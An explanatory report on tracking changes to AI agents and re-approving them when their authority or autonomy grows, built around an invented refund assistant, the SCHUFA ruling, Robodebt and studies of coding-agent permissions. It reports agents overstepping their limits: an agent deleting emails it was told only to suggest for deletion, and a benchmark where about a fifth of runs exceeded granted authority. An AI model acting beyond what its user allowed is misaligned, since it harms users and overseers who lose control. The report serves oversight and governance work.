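# Version Tracking, Change Notification and Re-approval for AI Agents

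## What is approved when an AI agent is approved

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out with tools, within limits set by software and permissions. An organisation usually approves the system before it goes live, but its engineers keep changing it afterwards. If those changes let the system take actions it could previously only recommend, and nobody asks for a new approval, the organisation is running a system that no approver has examined.

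Approvals that go out of date are often for advisory workflows, whose output changes nothing until a person acts on it. Advisory use is still the most common kind in UK finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received answers from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

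### The parts of an agent

An agent is an assembly of parts, though it looks like one product to its users. Different people can change each part without consulting one another.

| Part | What it is | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that interprets a request and picks the next step | An outside supplier, which decides when to update or retire it; the organisation's engineers choose which version to call |
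| Instructions | Standing text that sets out the task and its limits | Developers, sometimes the business team |
| Tools | Functions the agent can call, such as reading a record or issuing a payment | Developers, and suppliers for tools the organisation does not run itself |
| Credentials | The accounts and keys that other systems check before a tool works | Security, engineering or IT |
| Memory | Information that the agent keeps from one session to the next | Nobody edits it from day to day; it builds up through use, under rules the developers set |
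| Harness | The software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and approval settings | Developers, or the vendor of the agent platform |
| Approval settings | Rules on which actions must wait for a person | Whoever administers the harness, often at the business owner's request |

Outside suppliers provide the components in several of these rows. The consultancy Bain lists foundation models, external tools, retrieval services and connectors among the components that an organisation uses but does not own, and notes that the organisation does not control when they are updated. Tools can also come through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by outside servers. The operator of such a server can change a tool without any action by the organisation's engineers.

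"Harness" also has a wider meaning. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA's "harness engineering" includes the controls and processes around a model as well as its environment. The narrower sense, which covers only software, is more useful for tracking change because software has versions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds learned skills, routing and subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task) to the list of things that can change. Shajari also points out that permission can become inappropriate even when the agent has not changed, for instance when a trading agent meets a market far more volatile than its evaluators assumed.

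Credentials have the least settled ownership. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write it. Security teams were the main owner of agents' access in 28% of organisations, developers in 21% and IT in 19%, while 9% had no clear owner. Only 18% of respondents said an agent's access normally depends on the agent's own permissions, while 23% said it follows the permissions of the person making the request. In the second case, an agent's access can widen when someone in the finance department is promoted, with no change to the agent for anyone to review.

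### What an approval records

Capability is what the agent is technically able to do. Authority is what the organisation permits it to do, including limits on amount, target and circumstances. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person deciding each step. Each can change without the others. An agent with an administrator's key to a customer database has the capability to delete every record, even if it has authority only to read them.

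Agent approvals have no standard form, but the central registry Bain describes comes close to one. Each entry records an agent's permissions, degree of autonomy, owner, life-cycle stage and permitted models. A careful approver would add the agent's purpose and the tests behind the decision. The approved baseline is the recorded configuration, purpose and authority that the last formal approval covered. The configuration can be kept in a manifest, a machine-readable list of the agent's parts. An unapproved extension is an increase in authority or autonomy that no formal approval covers. A gain in capability alone is therefore not an extension, though it often comes just before one.

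Several people contribute to the decision. The developer describes the system and supplies test results. The business owner, such as the head of customer service, states what the system is for and is accountable for the outcome. A risk reviewer checks both against the organisation's rules. Banks and many other large companies split this review between a first-line specialist inside the business team and a second-line function outside it, which sets minimum requirements. Bain advises involving the second line during development, so that its staff know the system before they are asked to approve it.

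The outside supplier mostly provides documents and a contract, and both may be of little help. APRA (2026), Australia's prudential regulator, reviewed selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. In its letter on the review, it criticised boards for relying too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries. It also found little sign of contract terms covering model updates.

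Many organisations have no baseline against which to judge whether an agent has exceeded its authority. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *AI adoption survey 2026* (2026) found that 32% of businesses used AI, double the year before, based on 3,503 telephone interviews with firms of five or more employees. Saxton's *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (2026) reports that most businesses in the accompanying in-depth interviews had no documented policy or governance for AI. At such a firm, an agent's authority can grow without anyone breaking a rule, and an auditor would struggle to show afterwards that it had grown.

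### An invented example: the refund assistant

A hypothetical retailer has an assistant that reads a customer's message and order history and recommends a refund. An employee reads the recommendation and decides whether to issue the refund through the payment system. The approval names the model version, gives the assistant read-only access to orders and no access to payments, and states that a person decides every refund. Over the following year, engineers close five tickets.

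1. Staff complain about retyping amounts into a second screen, so a developer adds a one-click "apply" button beside each recommendation. It issues the refund under the employee's own login. To the developer this is an interface fix: the same person makes the same decision with fewer keystrokes.
2. The button fails whenever an employee's session has expired. An engineer gives the assistant its own credential, with write access to the payment system, and files the work as a bug fix. Staff notice no difference, since a refund still goes out only when somebody clicks.
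3. Before the Christmas peak the head of customer service observes that staff accept nearly every small recommendation, and asks for automatic refunds under €50. An engineer changes one approval setting. To the manager it is a sensible saving on trivial sums.
4. The limit rises to €75, and later to €100, €150, €200 and €250. Each request cites the good results under the previous limit, and no single rise exceeds half of it.
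5. The supplier announces that it will retire the model version in use. An engineer switches the assistant to the successor, reruns the usual tests and finds no failures. This is maintenance, and staying on the old version is not an option for long.

The workflow stops being advisory when automatic refunds begin, but the ticket that begins them is small only because earlier tickets had already made most of the changes needed. The engineer considered write access to payments safe because a person still had to click to issue a refund. The manager who later removed the click may never have known that it was the safeguard. Each increase in the refund limit looks modest next to the previous one, but nobody compared the increases with the approved baseline, which allowed no automatic refunds.

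The problem with the model update is harder to see. The original reviewer assessed a model whose mistakes an employee would catch. Its successor pays out up to €250 without an employee checking. Tests from the advisory period may show only that its recommendations are sensible in ordinary cases, and may provide little evidence of how it handles a customer who has worked out how to talk it into a refund.

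None of these people need be careless or evasive, but a team that expects a long review has some incentive to see its change as routine. Participants in industry roundtables held by the Bank of England (2026) said that second-line caution may delay the deployment of AI, though they disagreed about whether that much caution was right.

Researchers have begun to name the general problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes "tool-set drift", a gradual change on the operator's side after which the approved scope may no longer describe the running agent. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ask when an existing grant of authority remains valid as an agent evolves, which they call authorization continuity. In their model, the person granting authority sets a ceiling at the start. Evidence the agent produces can change its authority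 below that ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling. Under this model, a good record under the retailer's €50 limit could not have justified €75. Someone would have had to ask the person who set the ceiling for a higher one.

### Declining accuracy and overstepping agents

Unapproved extension of an assistant's authority is easily confused with drift, in which a model's accuracy declines because the data around it change. Suppose the retailer starts selling furniture, and the assistant, which handled clothing returns well, begins to recommend poor refunds. This is drift, because the assistant's authority is unchanged. The remedy is monitoring, followed by new data or a new model, but APRA found that few of the institutions it reviewed had continuous checks that could catch such drift in good time. Extension can occur without any decline in accuracy, and it tends to accompany good performance,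 because a run of accurate recommendations is the best argument for removing the person who checks them.

Confusion also arises when an agent oversteps permissions nobody has changed. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so, but it started deleting emails. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), her instruction appears to have dropped out of the model's working memory as it processed a large inbox. From outside, this looks just like the retailer's case, in which a recommender began to act. But no engineer had altered a setting, so a review of engineering changes would have found nothing.

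SmarterArticles also describes AuthorizationBench, a benchmark that researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina used to measure such behaviour. They ran four models in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort, through 286 tasks. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent took at least one action outside the authority its user had given. Rates ranged from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst, and did not correlate with how often an agent completed its task. The researchers built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to exceed their authority, so the 19.2% figure is not a rate for everyday use. Because task completion and overstepping were uncorrelated, a better score on refunds would not show that the retailer's updated model stays within its limits.

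*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) defines overstepping as a series of steps that each look reasonable but add up to an overreach. This would describe the five tickets fairly well, except that the paper is concerned with steps an agent takes during a task, while at the retailer employees took them over a year. The controls therefore differ. Soto (2026), in *When One Task Becomes Another*, proposes that the surrounding system, rather than the agent, should reauthorise the work whenever one task turns materially into another. That would restrain an agent that improvises, but it would not prevent a €240 refund that the settings allow.

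Some cases fall in between. *Authorization Architectures* gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do whatever the package can do. The agent acts on its own, but the installation changes its configuration, which no longer matches what was approved.

### How often it happens

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure unapproved extension directly. A direct question would be whether any agent had gained authority or autonomy since its last formal approval without a new approval. The nearest surveys cover agents that exceed their permissions or intended scope. A question about that can miss the retailer's case, because once the setting has changed, an automatic refund of €40 is within the assistant's permissions and a security manager could truthfully report no violations.

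The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran the largest of these surveys, questioning 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025. Its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions and that 8% said this never happens. Zenity (2026), the security vendor that paid for the survey and co-wrote the questionnaire, paraphrases the question as how often agents exceed intended permissions, "taking actions beyond what they were designed or authorized to do". That wording covers several kinds of failure. The Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) traces violations to over-broad access and ambiguous instructions as well as to improvisation by agents. Its example is a procurement agent that should suggest vendors but instead emails one for a quote. A respondent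 would give the same answer whether the agent did that unprompted or somebody had switched the feature on.

A second vendor-funded survey has the same weakness. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, and 65% said their organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. The survey's results on access are more relevant to approvals. SecurityBrief UK reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only a third gave agents the least access necessary. The rest relied on broad standing permissions, which they reviewed periodically, rarely or never.

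Collections of incidents provide a little evidence. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classes 56 of 695 incidents, about 8%, as behaviour that drifted over repeated interaction. It describes the failure as permission that remains available after the conditions under which it was granted have changed. But most of the 56 arose from what the agent retained between exchanges, so they are closer to an agent overstepping its permission than to anything an engineer did. A set of known incidents also cannot give a rate because it has no denominator.

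Official surveys are more independent, but they don't track changes in autonomy either. The Bank of England and FCA figures describe agents at one date, so they cannot show how many of the 46% of firms with rule-bound execution started with decision support. Figures on autonomy depend heavily on definitions. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 Cloud Security Alliance report in which 93% of financial firms with agents gave them autonomy, compared with the 2% with "broad autonomy" in the Bank's survey.

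APRA's review is the best independent evidence on unapproved extension, though it describes the conditions that allow it and gives no rates. APRA found weak change management for AI after deployment, and release controls strained by the volume and speed of AI-assisted software development. It also found institutions relying on point-in-time assurance for systems that keep changing. These were among Australia's largest financial institutions, with risk functions that most retailers lack. How often unapproved extension happens is unknown, but at firms like these a series of tickets like the retailer's could plausibly go through without anyone reopening the approval.

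## Where advice ends and action begins

Whether an assistant still only advises depends on its capability, authority and autonomy together. At the retailer, any one of them could rise alone.

The second ticket raised only the assistant's capability. With its own credential, the assistant could technically issue any refund at any hour, but the retailer still wanted it to issue only the refunds that an employee had clicked, and an employee still decided each one. The credential nevertheless departed from the approved baseline, because the approval had ruled out access to payments. Authority alone would rise if the retailer had confined the assistant to consumer orders and then let it recommend refunds to business customers, because it could already read those orders and staff would still make the decisions. Autonomy alone would rise if an "apply all" button issued a morning's forty recommendations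 in one click. The assistant's abilities and the refunds the retailer permitted would not change, but nobody would decide each refund individually.

The automatic refunds in the third ticket increased both the agent's autonomy and its authority, because the retailer dropped a condition it had required for any refund. They needed no new capability, so a reviewer who searched that ticket for new tools or credentials would have found none.

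### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. The paper treats autonomy as a choice separate from capability, since a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. It also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has low agency and high autonomy. The paper's scale has five levels, each named after the user's role.

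| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request or makes suggestions, and carries out none without approval | Plans and directs the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans with the user and works on its own share | Edits the plan, divides the tasks and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for advice | Gives feedback and direction, but may be unable to take over |
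| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs sign-off | Confirms, rejects or supplies a missing password |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, acts and gets past obstacles alone | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

The workflow that the retailer approved sits at level 1. The one-click refund button fits level 1 and level 4 equally well. In Feng and colleagues' account, a level 1 agent can carry out a suggestion once the user approves it, while a level 4 agent picks an option and asks only for confirmation. If the button is level 4, the assistant jumped from level 1 to level 4 when a developer added the button to save staff some typing. The assistant's separate credential did not affect its level.

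Once automatic refunds begin, the workflow as a whole is at level 4, and the €50 limit determines which refunds need sign-off. Refunds below the limit run at close to level 5. Raising the limit to €250 or switching to the new model leaves the workflow at level 4. An approval that recorded only "level 4" would cover a limit of any size, so the approval also has to state the authority.

Who counts as the user is also somewhat unclear. Feng and colleagues mean whoever makes the initial request. For an automatic refund, that is arguably the customer, who is closely involved and wants the money. An organisation that adopts the scale should instead ask what role remains for someone acting on the organisation's behalf.

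The proposed test for assigning a level has a different weakness. It measures how much supervision an agent needs, but an approver also has to know how much it gets in daily use. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then with approvals, then with fuller advice, until it reaches a chosen accuracy. The least help it needed determines its level. An accurate refund assistant would pass unaided and score level 5, even if in daily use it could not issue a refund unless a person approved each payment.

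### Recommendations that people always accept

Suppose 3% of the assistant's recommendations are wrong. A flawless reviewer accepts the other 97%. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random has the same acceptance rate, but lets through 97% of the mistakes on average. We therefore can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether a reviewer is exercising judgment.

European data protection law has faced a similar problem. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for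 the data it held on her. It disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The Court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that somebody will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. It therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision, provided that the lender draws strongly on it.

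The Court also considered the argument that a score is only preparation for somebody else's decision, and found that accepting it would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it generally would not know how the score was produced. Under the judgment, such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and safeguards apply in each case.

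The judgment sets no threshold for how much reliance is too much. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court took the heavy reliance on scores from the referring court's description. The case also concerned separate companies and a refusal of credit, so a €40 refund inside one retailer might well fall outside Article 22. The reasoning is still useful to an approver because it makes a score's status depend on how people use it. If a bank that weighed a score against other evidence slipped into refusing credit automatically when the score was low, the score would become a decision without any change to the software.

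A ranking can be closer to an action than a score is, because the people at the bottom can lose out without anyone rejecting them. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, an agent ranks them and a recruiter reads the first 20 applications. The files will record a human decision on each of those 20 but none on the other 380, whose applications ended because of the ranking. The GDPR's examples of automated decisions, which the Court cites, include online recruitment without human intervention. The ranking is therefore advice about the first 20 applicants and action against the rest, regardless of what the EU AI Act's separate exemption for preparatory tasks may allow.

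One way to avoid these difficulties is to use a definition that covers both advice and action. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, on automated decision-making, includes systems that recommend a decision or guide a person through the facts, as well as systems that decide. That may suit a law meant to protect everyone affected, but it doesn't help detect when a system moves from recommending to deciding, because the definition covers the system before and after the change.

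### Actions that go ahead unless somebody objects

An email assistant that drafts a reply and waits for an employee to press "send" is advisory. If it instead sends the draft after ten minutes unless somebody cancels, the employee may see the same text and have just as much power to stop it, but the email will go out even if the employee is at lunch. Australia's Robodebt scheme also acted on a national scale unless someone objected, and the people who had to object were welfare recipients.

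Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the overview of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which traced the scheme's history. For years the Department of Human Services had compared the income that recipients declared with the income that their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch prompted only an inquiry. Compliance officers checked the most suspicious files, about 20,000 a year, and contacted the recipients. If that did not settle the matter, they required the employer to supply details. The department could raise a debt only after this process.

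In February 2015 the Minister for Social Services agreed that officials should develop a new process, after a briefing that said the process would need a change in the law. The proposal that Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved on 25 March said no legislation was necessary and the way income was assessed would not change. It did not mention averaging, on which the scheme depended. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officers of another department who were working on the proposal. It made a similar finding about a second official, who misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017.

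Averaging spreads a person's reported earnings evenly over the fortnights in the period. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, and so to have claimed benefits while earning. Australian law based entitlement on actual income in each fortnight. Officers had used averages before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement.

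Under the new process, the department sent a letter asking the recipient to explain the discrepancy online. If no reply came, the system averaged the income and raised a debt. It did the same if the recipient confirmed the annual figure, and many did so without being warned of the consequence. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most debts would be raised against people who had not replied. In September 2016 it moved from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

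Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, quote the Royal Commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. They also stress that the software was simple, following fixed rules without machine learning. In the earlier phase, in 2015, employees handled the cases, but they already followed the rule that an unanswered letter led to a debt based on tax data, so in those cases the online system replaced people who had little left to decide.

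Newspapers were widely reporting wrongly issued debts by the start of 2017, but the scheme continued under new names. The Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission lists 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 under the two later versions, so about four-fifths came after the problems were public. In November 2019, following advice from the Solicitor-General, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The scheme was meant to save money, but Murray and colleagues put its cost at A$565 million.

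Officials intended from the start for Robodebt to remove most of the human work, because the savings depended on it, so the change did not grow out of small engineering tickets. Like the refund assistant, though, Robodebt looked familiar. Data matching and debt recovery were both old, and ministers maintained in 2017 that the system had not changed. But a recipient's silence, which used to leave a compliance officer with more work to do, now produced a debt.

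### Read-only tools that disclose data

Read access can disclose data, because a query sends information to whoever runs the tool. Approvers often treat it as harmless because reading a record doesn't change it. Suppose the refund assistant checks a suspicious claim by sending the customer's name, address and complaint to an outside fraud-detection service. The developer can accurately describe the tool as read-only, since no record at the retailer changes, but the retailer has given personal data to another company and cannot take it back. If the retailer ran the service itself, the query would disclose nothing to outsiders.

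Reading data can also be risky when the data stay where they are. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude rated the risk of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents on a scale of 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, compared with 3.6 for deploying fixes to live web applications. Anthropic treats the scores as rough comparisons, and a language model's rating is weak evidence of actual harm. Still, the scores suggest that dividing tools into "read" and "write" ranks their danger poorly. An approver would learn more by asking what information a tool discloses, who receives it and whether anyone could undo the disclosure.

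### Changes that users make themselves

Users can raise an agent's autonomy without an engineer's help. The best measurements come from Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user told it to stop asking. The study covered interactive sessions by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

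The longest turns, or uninterrupted stretches of work, also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth in the longest turns was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. An organisation that reviewed its agent only when a new model arrived would have missed much of this growth.

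Anthropic thinks experienced users still supervise the agent. They interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they watch the work and step in when needed. This is plausible for software, but not every interruption is a safety check. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Programmers can also, as Anthropic acknowledges, test code and discard it before release, whereas a customer service employee who notices a bad refund after it has been paid has to ask the customer to return the money.

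The figures also cover only one product from one supplier. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start, so the difference between new and experienced users may overstate how much individual users change. Because the default was to ask every time, some of the shift may be users setting the product up as they had always wanted it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, perhaps because a plan gives them more to think about than yet another request to run a command.

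To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, who may refuse more often in ordinary work. Anthropic was also arguing for the automated check, which it was about to turn on for most customers. The study is still much better evidence about human review than an approval rate, because the researchers knew which request should have been refused.

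Anthropic then changed the default. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans ran in "auto mode", in which the automated check replaces most requests for permission. Users who had set a different default kept it, and large corporate customers initially had to opt in. If a small team had never changed the setting, its agent now asked for permission much less often. This may well have made the team safer if its members had been approving requests without reading them. But if the team had approved the agent on the basis that a person would confirm each command, that approval no longer matched how the agent worked.

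These cases show a disagreement about what "autonomy" means. Feng and colleagues tie it to an agent's design, so the agent's level stays the same when its user stops reading. Anthropic treats it as emerging from the model, the product and how the user supervises. The design-based definition is easier to write into an approval and check against a configuration. Anthropic's is better for deciding whether a workflow still only advises, because a bank that refuses everyone with a low score and an employee who clicks without reading have both changed the outcome without changing the design.

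### Testing whether a workflow now takes action

The reviewer can sort most of these cases by asking what would happen if nobody did anything after a given output appeared. The output is advice if nothing would happen, and action if money would move, an email would go out, a debt would arise or an applicant would drop out of consideration. This test also classifies the outside fraud check as action, provided that the reviewer counts the agent's queries as outputs. A business owner can apply it without understanding the model or reading code. The reviewer should test the workflow as people use it, with each user's settings and the supplier's current defaults, because the version in the developers' files may still include an approval step that is no longer used in practice.

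The test fails when a person acts without exercising judgment, since a reflexive click passes as a human decision. The reviewer therefore also needs evidence that people reject bad recommendations. Those people must have enough time and information to disagree, which banks relying on an unexplained score do not have. The most direct way to get this evidence is to plant errors, as Anthropic did, with a safeguard so that accepting one does no harm. The reviewer should repeat the exercise from time to time, since people's approval habits can change without anyone filing a change ticket.

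Under the simple test, the retailer's assistant began acting at the third ticket, but planting errors might have shown that it began earlier. Staff were accepting nearly every small recommendation by then, which could have meant that the assistant was very good or that staff had stopped reading. To find out, the retailer could have planted 20 wrong recommendations and blocked the payments. If staff had caught only two, the retailer could have concluded with 95% confidence that they were missing at least two-thirds of such errors. The assistant would then have been deciding small refunds for some time before anyone proposed letting it do so.

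## Identifying the version that was approved

Anyone checking whether the refund assistant is still covered by its approval needs a record of what the approver examined. The product's name doesn't identify the approved version, because staff called it the refund assistant both before and after the five tickets. A version number is more precise, but it usually applies to only one part, such as the model or the harness, and the other parts can change while the number stays the same.

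The model's name identifies only part of a coding agent. For *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) intercepted the first request that each of 1,886 releases of five coding agents sent to its model. The request from a recent release of Claude Code was 74,078 characters long. Tool definitions made up 77% of it, and the system prompt, which holds the main standing instructions, made up 13%. The paper also cites a study of 35 releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code, in which the text processed per task rose by about 70% while the model stayed the same.

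The harness's version number is a poor substitute. Only 29% of the new releases changed the instructions or tools, so someone who reopened an approval at every new number would usually find both unchanged. The true share may be higher, because agents load some instructions after the first request. An agent can also change while the number stays the same, because a feature flag (a switch that turns a function on or off without a new release) can determine whether the model receives a passage of instructions. Rounding the number hides more changes. An approval for "Claude Code 2.1" would have covered both 2.1.69, which replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool for finding others on demand, and 2.1.70, which restored them a day later.

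Some changes are in code that few people would think of as part of the agent. The developers of one coding agent changed the code that translates the model's tool requests between versions 0.4.1 and 0.5.0. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) links this change to a subtle loss of quality that tests of the tools themselves could not detect. Across that agent's releases, large changes to the layer connecting it to its model correlated fairly weakly with worse results.

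### What a manifest has to record

The first line of a manifest is the exact model version. Suppliers also offer aliases, names that point to whichever version the supplier currently chooses. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company updated the model behind the alias "chat-latest" on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. An approval of that alias on 1 June would have covered four successive versions by mid-October. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

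Aliases can be hard to recognise. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version, whereas "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the newest dated version of that release. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* says customers can lock in a version by using a snapshot, but it lists only the undated name "gpt-6-astra". An engineer filling in the manifest should check the supplier's rule for each name.

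The manifest also needs the full text of the instructions, including any that the supplier writes. This matters most to organisations that buy a finished product. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat products, and *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) compared 12 dated releases of the prompt for its Sonnet models. On average, each new release added or removed 1,319 words but the net change was only 362 words, so tracking only the prompt's length would have missed most of the rewriting.

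The manifest should include full tool definitions, because they often contain instructions too. One Claude Code tool has a 19,290-character description, which is longer than all of the agent's other instruction text, and part of it restricts when the model may use the tool. A manifest that listed only the tool's name would not show whether the supplier had removed that restriction.

For credentials, the manifest should list each account the agent uses and what that account can read or change. If the agent borrows the access of whoever is using it, the manifest should record that rule and the widest access it allows. The manifest should also specify what each spending limit covers, because the term can mean a cap on the model bill or a cap on the money the agent can pay out. Since July 2026, OpenAI's customers have been able to set a hard monthly cap on what they pay for its models. Such a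 cap would limit the retailer's model bill, but the agent could still refund €10,000 in a single cheap request.

Approval settings are easy to overlook because they can be small. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI added a field to its service for building agents. If a developer sets it to "auto_review", a model approves or denies certain tool and permission requests. If an organisation approved an agent on the basis that a person would answer those requests, a one-line change could remove that person. The manifest should therefore record which actions need approval and who or what gives it. It should also record any feature flag that affects what the agent can do.

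Many agents now load skills, which are packaged instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. In *How Agent Skills Evolve*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) traced 84,200 skills through 750,898 changes on GitHub. The gap between consecutive changes to a skill was a week or less in 83.1% of cases. Most skills then settled down, and 58.5% had fewer than five changes after their creation. They excluded skills with three or fewer recorded versions, so skills in general probably change less than this. But an approver who reviews a skill during a burst of edits is likely to see a draft.

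The intention behind such an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners on 876 changes that developers had apparently made to improve security. One scanner reported fewer serious warnings after 15% of the changes and more after 12.5%. The other reported fewer after 11% and more after 7%. Scanners miss things, so some of the other changes may have helped, but labeling an edit a "security fix" does not justify leaving a skill's new version out of the manifest.

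The last entry covers outside dependencies, such as software packages, MCP servers and other companies' services. These can change while an agent is working. Since 30 October, OpenAI has let developers replace the whole list of tools in a running session, and changes to MCP servers take effect the next time the agent calls the model. A manifest that the harness saves only at the start of a session may therefore be wrong by the end.

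### The refund assistant before and after write access

The retailer's manifest could fit on a page. The manifest below compares the approved baseline with the assistant after the second ticket, when an engineer gave it its own access to payments.

| Line | Approved baseline | After the second ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier's dated version of 15 January | Same |
| Instructions | Refund guidance, version 4 | Same |
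| Tools | Read message; read order | Read message; read order; issue refund |
| Credentials | Orders: read | Orders: read; payments: write |
| Refund limit | Not applicable | None |
| Monthly cap on model costs | €800 | Same |
| Approval setting | An employee decides every refund | Same |
| Feature flags | None | "Apply" button on |
| Memory between sessions | None | Same |
| Outside dependencies | Model supplier | Model supplier; payment provider |

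Because the model and instructions have not changed, the original tests of the assistant's recommendations still apply. The new tool is the clearest sign that the assistant has changed, since an assistant that only recommends refunds does not need a tool to issue them. The new credential matters even more, because a bug in the button or a stolen key could now send money out.

The refund limit is the easiest line to misread because "not applicable" and "none" look similar. "Not applicable" meant the assistant could not pay anyone, while "none" means it can pay any amount.

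The approval setting did not change, but after the second ticket it became the main safeguard. Under the baseline, an employee had to open a separate system to issue a refund, so the assistant could not have paid anyone even if the setting had failed. A reviewer who read only the changed lines would have missed that the retailer now depends far more on the setting.

### Changes that developers do not explain

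An organisation without a manifest cannot rely on its code repository to reconstruct one, because the short messages developers attach to each set of changes, or commit, often leave out changes to prompts. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Of 931 commit messages, only 204 (21.9%) mentioned the prompt. Most of those were generic, such as "Update prompts", and only 62 gave any detail.

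Paixão and colleagues have a newer and apparently better figure, from tracing changes in four open-source coding agents to 496 pieces of development work. The developers explained why they had changed the instructions or tools in 48% of these. In another 42% they explained only the accompanying code, such as a new feature, and in the rest they gave no reason.

This doesn't show that developers have become more careful since 2024, because Tafreshipour and colleagues searched only commit messages, whereas Paixão and colleagues also read developers' review discussions. The later study also covers well-known products with many contributors. Review does seem to help, since developers gave no reason for 38% of the changes that bypassed the usual review request, compared with 7% of those that went through one.

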